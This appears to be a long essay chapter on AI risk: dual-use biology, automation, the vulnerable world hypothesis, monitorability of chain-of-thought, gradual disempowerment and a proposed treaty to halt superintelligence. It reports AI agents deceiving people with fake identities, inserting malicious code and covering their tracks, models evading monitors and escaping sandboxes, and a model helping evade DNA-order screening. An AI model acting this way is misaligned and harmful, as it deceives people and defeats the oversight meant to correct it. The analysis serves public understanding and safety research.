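Many modern medicines are proteins that attach to a particular target in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how general-purpose models could design new proteins. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code that generated shapes to fit them. Specialised biology models then suggested the chemical sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets. Five attached to PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system.

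Nobody has shown that these designs could make a weapon. But knowing what a molecule will do to the body can help people cause harm as well as treat disease. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for drugs. Their software normally avoided poisonous molecules, and they changed it to look for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents, but the researchers made none of them.

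To turn a design into a weapon, someone still has to obtain materials, make the substance and spread it, which takes practical skill, equipment and suppliers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with the hands-on part. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models of mid-2025 without the usual filters on dangerous topics.

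Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often proposed the wrong genetic sequences and chemicals, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong.

The result is reassuring, but less so than it first appears. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

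Models have also improved since the trial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with about 22% for experts. But the models in the trial already outscored experts on similar tests and still helped beginners very little, so the new score doesn't show how much a beginner would gain now. A trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer, may gain much more.

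Whether the harms can be separated from the benefits depends a great deal on which version of a model people can use. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological dangers, asked versions of GPT-6.2 for help in evading the checks that companies run before they sell made-to-order DNA. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused all the requests throughout the testing. A law requiring all DNA suppliers to check their orders would also protect people from customers who don't use AI.

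Deciding whom to refuse is harder, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked one piece of virus research partly because it could tell that the work was meant for a military institute, though the company didn't know whether anyone intended a weapon. Anthropic has also warned that people could use beneficial research as cover for harmful work, according to KEYT.

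### Automating work

When AI automates a task, the money that customers save can be the same money that workers lose. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and an AI system can do it for $20. If competition forces the price down to $20, customers gain $80. If the worker can't earn more than $20 doing anything else, they can keep the work only by accepting $20, so they lose the $80 that customers gain. If they can earn $70 elsewhere, they lose $30. A tax on the customers' gain could then repay the worker's $30 and leave customers $50 better off.

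If an AI system makes a task cheaper by replacing the worker, no engineer can design it to protect that worker's wage. But a government can use taxes, benefits or shared ownership of the machines to decide who gets the gain. In principle, lost wages are the easiest harm in this debate to separate from the benefit, and doing so needs no scientific breakthrough.

Governments often fail to compensate the people who lose out, though. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that public payments rose in American areas whose factories lost out to Chinese imports, but replaced only a small part of the lost income. AI could make compensation harder if the owners of the machines are abroad, or if workers are no longer needed and so lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike. Money also wouldn't replace the other things people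 get from a job.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A society can tolerate dual use as long as it can absorb the harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if it couldn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

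Nuclear weapons could have been much easier to make. They need material that only a large industry can produce, but physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure of that before they did the research. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and an electric current. Governments could hardly have prevented this by banning glass, metal and electricity.

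He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

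The danger comes from the number of people who have the ability. If each of *N* people has a chance *ε* of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

Suppose *ε* is one in a million. If 1,000 people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If a million have it, the risk is about 63%. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts would cut this to about 1%. Restricting access and improving defences can therefore each greatly reduce the risk, even if nobody's motives change.

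Among the possible harms of AI, cheap biological weapons would be the closest to the easy nuclear bomb. The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone better fits another of Bostrom's types, in which a technology has a hidden danger and its inventors cause a disaster by accident. Limiting access to careful people would not prevent this, because even one careful user could cause the disaster.

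Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global government. He accepts that these powers would also be dangerous, since a state that could watch everyone closely enough to stop every terrorist could also make itself impossible to remove. He does not claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence either way, because people in a world that had drawn one might not have lived to consider the question.

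### Building the defences first

The picture of the urn leaves out that one invention can make another less dangerous. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues build on this idea, arguing that funders and governments should speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. A technology that reduces risk may make a risky one safer, protect people from it, or replace it with something that brings similar benefits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He hopes that better defences would let people stay safe without the surveillance that Bostrom considers.

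Harms are easiest to separate from benefits when a defence has little use in attack. Clean air systems in buildings remove both natural and engineered viruses, and they can't be used as weapons. But attackers and defenders use the same tools to find flaws in software, so defenders gain only time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in August 2026 a group of companies called for faster use of AI in defence and predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks within months. Installing air filters in the world's schools and offices would take far longer than that.

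The strategy is weakest against a hostile superintelligence, because people would have to prepare for methods they had not thought of. Buterin recognised the timing problem in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He suggested, as a last resort, cutting the computing power available worldwide by 90% to 99% for a year or two to give humanity time to prepare.

### Limiting who has the ability

*Project Glasswing* limited a whole model to chosen organisations. Developers could instead give everybody the model but restrict some answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that sorts each answer into a category of risk and provides it only if the user's verified credentials match. A verified virologist could then get answers about viruses that other users could not. Anthropic already lets security professionals apply for exemptions from some of its safeguards.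 However, verifying who people are doesn't establish what they intend, as Anthropic found with the virus research.

A tricked or stolen model would still contain the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental way to remove it, developed with AE Studio. Researchers add spare groups of artificial neurons to a model, one for each dangerous subject. When the training text is about virology, training changes only the virology group. The developers can later delete that group, or keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible models.

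Deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was no easier to restore with further training on a little harmful data. The method worked on models with up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and Anthropic has not used it in its products. The company warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Virology knowledge may be removable without much damage to other abilities, since few other tasks need it. Hacking ability probably isn't, if it really follows from being good at programming.

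Such limits cover only the models whose makers adopt them. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, users can remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Restricting access therefore gives defenders a few months' head start, which helps much more with software they can repair in that time than with a weapon that has no defence. Amodei argues in a statement for Anthropic that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce the danger, because the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

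### Building narrow systems

Developers could also avoid giving one system all the abilities that together make AI dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre identifies these as high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants people to build tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has greatly advanced biology, and it doesn't make plans or act on its own.

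Narrow tools would remove much of the danger of losing control, but less of the danger of misuse. Urbina's software was narrow, and it found nerve agents. A system that only writes code could still be very good at hacking. General models are also more convenient, since a scientist can give GPT-6.2 a new task by changing the instructions, whereas a specialised program may need retraining. OpenAI reported that an internal general model matched or beat specialised ones on many protein tasks. But it acknowledged that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein designer, had reported a higher success rate than GPT-6.2's, although the two tests may not be comparable. For now, narrow tools can still deliver much of the benefit in protein design.

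### What it would cost to refuse

Amodei hopes that AI will soon cure most major diseases, and he counts losing those cures as a drawback of stopping AI development. He adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

The first drawback of delay is large, but we can compare it with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that it could have prevented, or about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%. If that outcome is extinction, lowering the chance to 24.5% would be enough.

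Longer delays are harder to justify in this way. A 50-year halt would have to lower the risk by around 18 percentage points, and a permanent one would mean nobody ever received the cures. The answer changes for people who also count future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

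Amodei's point about authoritarian states is a good objection to one side stopping alone, but not to a halt that includes those states. It no longer holds if nobody could control the system. He also wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would slow China without speeding up anyone else.

People who favour a halt reply that most of the benefits don't need a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, for example, would let everyone keep the AI they already have. Present models can already design proteins that attach to a cancer target, and find software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Much of the remaining work is in clinical trials and repairs. But treating ageing, or diseases that scientists barely understand, may need far more ability than today's systems have, and nobody knows how much. A halt at the present level also wouldn't stop the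 misuse of existing models, which include some that outscore virologists and some that break into computers.

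## Will people still be able to intervene when it matters?

People can stop or correct an AI system only if they notice that something is wrong while they can still act. They could lose that ability if proof of the danger comes too late, if AI systems become too hard to monitor, or if institutions come to rely on AI so heavily that people no longer have a real say in them. Critics of this worry expect recoverable accidents to come first, and they expect society to adopt AI slowly enough to adapt.

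### Proof that comes too late

Geoffrey Irving studied the risks of AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He believes that researchers won't settle their basic disagreements about AI until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act without knowing who is right. He thinks they should pause AI development now.

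Irving's 50% reflects ignorance more than calculation. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news report, he used to give a range of 10% to 90%, couldn't narrow it, and decided it was most honest to give the middle. He doesn't expect to go below 10% or above 90% before humanity has either survived or died out. But the range is a judgement too, and someone who began with 1% to 30% would arrive at about 15% by the same method. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess.

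Irving thinks a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he considers these skills very close to what companies deliberately train for. If he is right, a model could acquire them just by getting better at its job, and nobody would see a separate dangerous step that they could refuse to take.

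Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue, in the online supplement to their book, that there is a strong chance nobody will know superintelligence is near until it is too late for governments to do anything about it (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). In *Will there be warning shots?* they add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect each escape attempt to be a little more competent than the last, and people to dismiss each one as old news until one succeeds.

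Whether it makes sense to wait for proof depends on how likely the proof is to arrive in time. Let *p* be the chance that going on leads to extinction, *q* the chance that clear evidence arrives while people can still stop, and *c* the cost of a halt as a share of the cost of extinction. A halt now costs *c*. Waiting costs nothing if AI turns out to be safe. If it is dangerous, people lose everything when the evidence comes too late, and pay *c* when it comes in time and they halt then:

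expected cost of waiting = *p* × [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *c*]

Halting now is the better choice if *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). That gives these limits on what a halt could cost and still be worth it:

| Chance that going on is fatal | Evidence never arrives in time | Arrives in time half the time | Arrives in time 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
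| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |

Suppose a 50-year halt is about 18% as bad as extinction, counting only the cures that people now alive would miss. At Irving's 50% risk, the halt is worth it if evidence has an even chance of arriving in time, but not if the chance is 90%. So two people who agree on the danger can disagree about a halt if only one of them expects a clear warning. The calculation assumes that a halt would work and that nobody halts because of a false alarm.

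It also assumes that a halt will be as easy later as it is now, and the British scholar David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have known then to plan for traffic jams and smog, and by the time those problems were clear, whole cities depended on cars.

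AI only partly fits this pattern. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in an afternoon, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Each firm that rebuilds its work around AI also makes a general shutdown more expensive, even where it remains technically easy.

Collingridge thought prediction would usually fail, so people should choose technologies and arrangements they could easily reverse. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was until this year head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave similar advice in lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later, when it matters. He puts the chance of an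 AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also warns that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds, because he expects AIs to have advantages over people in hacking, politics, robotics and new weapons.

### Systems that are harder to watch

A late warning is worse still if people can't see what AI systems are doing. Companies use AI models to read an agent's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of trouble. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list what has to be true for this to work:

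1. The model needs to write its reasoning down in order to solve hard problems.
2. The text is in readable human language.
3. The text matches what the model is really computing.
4. The monitor recognises a harmful plan when it reads one.
5. Reading the text reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

Unlike layered safeguards, this arrangement fails if any one of its conditions fails. If each of the first four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the monitor would catch only about 66% of harmful plans.

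The first link has weakened noticeably. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models.

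AISI found the same trend in its own tests of models before release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions, not their reasoning. AISI had warned of this erosion in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments and universities. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

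In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they also pointed to the models' design, the later stages of training and the wish to save computing power as causes. The problem is hard to avoid because a company that makes its model cleverer also makes it less dependent on notes. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which can change its notes is trying to deceive. In some of their tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

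OpenAI similarly says that most of the worrying results for Astra come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In its alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This is good news, but if a model misbehaves less often and hides it better, people could see fewer accidents and have less warning of the worst ones.

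Developers might be able to reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training largely restored readable reasoning in models that had lost it, and improved it in models that had not. The training didn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the models had no particular monitor to learn to evade. Training that instead punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat can backfire, because the model can escape the punishment by cheating without writing it down.

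People can also watch AI in other ways. Some companies sell detectors that read a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake than text. The programmer Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network traffic to AI monitors. He told Inc. Russia that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had watched its network closely enough before the summer's break-ins. Logs would work whatever the model was thinking, but they show an attack only once it has started. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

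Readable reasoning also costs money. A smaller model that writes a lot can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Davies and Bearman think most frontier developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to pay for it without knowing that its rivals will too. They want companies to publish a standard set of measurements, which would make a decline embarrassing and show each company what its rivals were doing. But they concede that Astra is a discouraging precedent, because OpenAI released the model even though its disclosure attracted a lot of criticism.

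Outsiders depend on such disclosures because they often can't test the models themselves. AISI tested Astra before its release. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not give AISI or any other organisation outside the United States early access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that the White House had then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

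Employees at AI companies may also find it harder to speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees who had raised concerns that its models were gaining a new capacity to conceal their thinking. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the dispute. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the only reason he was given was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the remaining employees can't be sure either, so some may keep quiet.

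### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI escaping or hiding anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could keep running without those reasons to look after people.

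People have economic influence because they earn wages and choose what to buy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI has lower costs, and its competitors have to do the same. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and firms do better by selling to the owners of machines or to other automated firms.

Culture changes through competition for attention. People have always written the songs, news stories and sermons that other people hear, and an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to lose them and die out. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without living by them, and can adjust those ideas to hold people's attention. Someone who talks with an AI companion every evening may get many of their opinions from it.

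Governments have needed their citizens' money and labour. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, pays 30% of it in tax, and receives $12,000 a year in schooling, health care and other services. A ruler who cared only about revenue would still provide the services, since the worker pays $15,000 in tax. If competition from AI cuts the wage to $20,000, the tax falls to $6,000, which is $6,000 less than the services cost. Rulers have also long faced the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of machines would remove that check.

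Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can pay for political influence and for media that make the change look natural, and a state that depends on those companies for revenue has little reason to restrain them. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it and none requires an AI with bad goals, but the result could still be a permanent loss of control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre describes the military version, in which generals defer to AI because they fear losing to an enemy that does.

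When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intends, since people could then use their AIs to notice the problem and protect their interests. He worried more that a small group would use AI to seize power. His objection is strong against the parts of the story in which people fail to see what is happening to them, but weaker where everyone sees it and anyone who stopped alone would lose out. A manager's perfectly obedient AI would still advise replacing the staff with AI if every rival was doing so. People might avoid this outcome if their AIs could also help them negotiate and enforce agreements, but no one knows whether they could.

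Another objection is that people have influence that doesn't depend on their work. Pensioners vote, own property and go to court, and governments work hard to win their support. But pensioners live in countries where most other adults work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work was needed. Countries that live on oil are a closer comparison. Many are autocracies whose governments depend little on taxing their people. Norway, however, was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. This suggests that people can avoid slow surrender if they build the institutions before the money arrives, which is Collingridge's problem again.

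### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should deliberately give up control. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Critics call this idea "handoverism". Axios described rival executives, including Altman, as pushing back in defence of human control.

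Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders since ancient Greece have promised faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts that autocracy delivers them, and thinks people should not trade away self-government even if it did. For tasks other than governing, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, he thinks letting AI do more is often desirable. He would still limit how far AI builds its own successors, because it might improve faster than people could control. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Amodei, confirms that Amodei has consistently held this view in public. The closest he found to an exception was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation.

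The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear in extreme cases, but gradual disempowerment happens in the cases between them. An official who asks an AI to summarise the evidence, draft the options and recommend one has given it only tasks. But if the official always accepts the recommendation, because checking takes weeks and the AI is nearly always right, the AI is in effect governing. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines because those that do so succeed.

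Jan Leike of Anthropic has also rejected the idea of a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using well-aligned AIs to monitor the rest, and to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But he thinks people will lose control on the present course. His approach would need a cap on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz believes that every plan for building superintelligence is a handover or something worse, and that the only alternative is not to build it.

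### Why people might keep control

Zack Korman, who runs Embroidery, a company that makes monitoring systems for AI agents, expects recoverable accidents to come before any unrecoverable ones, and to make people act. This has often happened with other technologies. Early steam boilers exploded, and engineers and legislators responded with inspections and standards long before anybody understood all the physics. An AI that tried to take over would probably also make its first attempts while it was still bad at it.

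In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case that people will still be able to intervene. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people let it do. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Hospitals, banks and power stations adopt new technology even more slowly, since mistakes there can kill people or lose money and regulators are watching. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals, and doctors learned to distrust it. Slow adoption gives people time to notice harm and respond before much depends on the system.

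Kapoor and Narayanan also favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from a shock, whatever caused it. Hospitals with offline backups can survive a cyberattack by a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI. Resilience is one answer to Irving's problem that needs no forecast, because people can build it without first settling who is right about superintelligence. They warn that tight restrictions could make society more fragile by leaving a few companies in control and fewer people able to study the technology and build defences.

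In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani updated this view to account for a year of rapid progress. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

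This is a good answer to gradual disempowerment, which happens only if institutions give way faster than voters and courts can respond. It is a weaker answer to Irving, because hospitals' slow adoption of AI doesn't slow down an AI company that uses its own models the week it makes them. Narayanan accepts an exception of this kind. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave in July, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as AI improving itself. Most of the systems that broke into other people's computers that summer were in tests, so the break-ins didn't depend on customers adopting them. Resilience would still help, because a plan to kill everyone has to get past software repairs, checks on DNA orders and vaccines, but it can't help anyone recover if the plan succeeds.

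### Did the events of 2026 act as warning shots?

A warning shot has to alarm people and get them to act. The Hugging Face attack and the other break-ins of 2026 were small enough to recover from, as Korman predicted. One of the most disturbing incidents happened at AISI, which reported in August that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken "sustained, potentially harmful" action against real people after it deliberately gave them internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When somebody spotted the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

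AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies also paused some training and tightened their controls. By 18 November OpenAI was running all frontier training without live internet access and regularly having teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

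Detection has improved the most. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that it took at least several days to detect the incidents known by early August, and weeks or months for some. When a model reached the internet during training at OpenAI in September, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. What matters for control is the time left over:

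time to spare = time until the harm is done − time to notice − time to respond

When OpenAI replayed the July attack, its new monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That would have left more than a day to respond, but only because the agents were slow. Faster or more skilful agents would eliminate that extra time even if the monitors worked just as well.

So far people have not become used to such incidents, contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. Companies were still disclosing them in October, and Anthropic was still adding restrictions in November. But people mostly fixed the faults the incidents exposed, such as open internet connections and missing monitors, and did much less about the kind of model that caused the incidents. No law has yet required companies to slow down.

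Experts also disagree about what the incidents were a warning of. Christiano says the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the incidents have little to do with extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk, he put that risk on a par with an alien landing and blamed science fiction for the worry. Kaplan is right that none of the agents tried to harm humanity, but that is less reassuring if a later group of agents could take the same steps with a more dangerous aim.

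Korman's expectation of early, visible accidents may also depend on agents writing out their reasoning. He called that reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, and compared it to a malicious program that announces it is malicious. Investigators relied on it to reconstruct the July attack, but GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, can do far more without writing out its reasoning.

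## Could the world stop building such systems?

Most doomers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so their claim that people can still avoid disaster depends on whether a halt could work. The United States and China could probably enforce one now if both wanted to, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Neither government has agreed to a halt, and enforcement will get harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

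### What an agreement would ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a treaty that would last until people can build a superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would get security and access to computing for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused.

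Developers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. The proposal would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, so Scher and colleagues chose low limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

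The treaty would also restrict research, because a cap on computing does not stop developers from finding better methods. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit just as fast:

limit after *n* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level that needs no approval today. After ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single modern chip could perform in under five hours. The trend might slow under a halt, since researchers need computing to test their ideas, but governments could not count on that.

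### How inspectors would find the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. A few governments could therefore count new chips as they leave the factories. Huawei already sells AI chips made in China with older machines, but under a treaty that included China, the Chinese government would help enforce the limits.

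Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them by combining sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

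Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its top speed, the limit on chips fits the limits on training quite well:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
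| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | More than two years |

A secret project to train a much stronger model would need far more equipment. Doing 10²⁶ operations in four months would take about 10,000 H100s, which with their cooling use as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes. Spies could look for that, but they would have little chance of noticing 16 chips in a basement.

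At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. They would need regular physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report from inside the chips.

### Research and punishment

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Under their proposal, governments would watch these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would show somebody had done forbidden research.

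Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal". Scher and colleagues do not specify these means, but compare them to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Yudkowsky was blunter in a 2023 essay for TIME, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

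A threat of force might deter a small country, but it would be much less believable between the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore depends on both of them wanting it to work.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. They would start with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about AI projects, because they accept that no government is ready for the full treaty.

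### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

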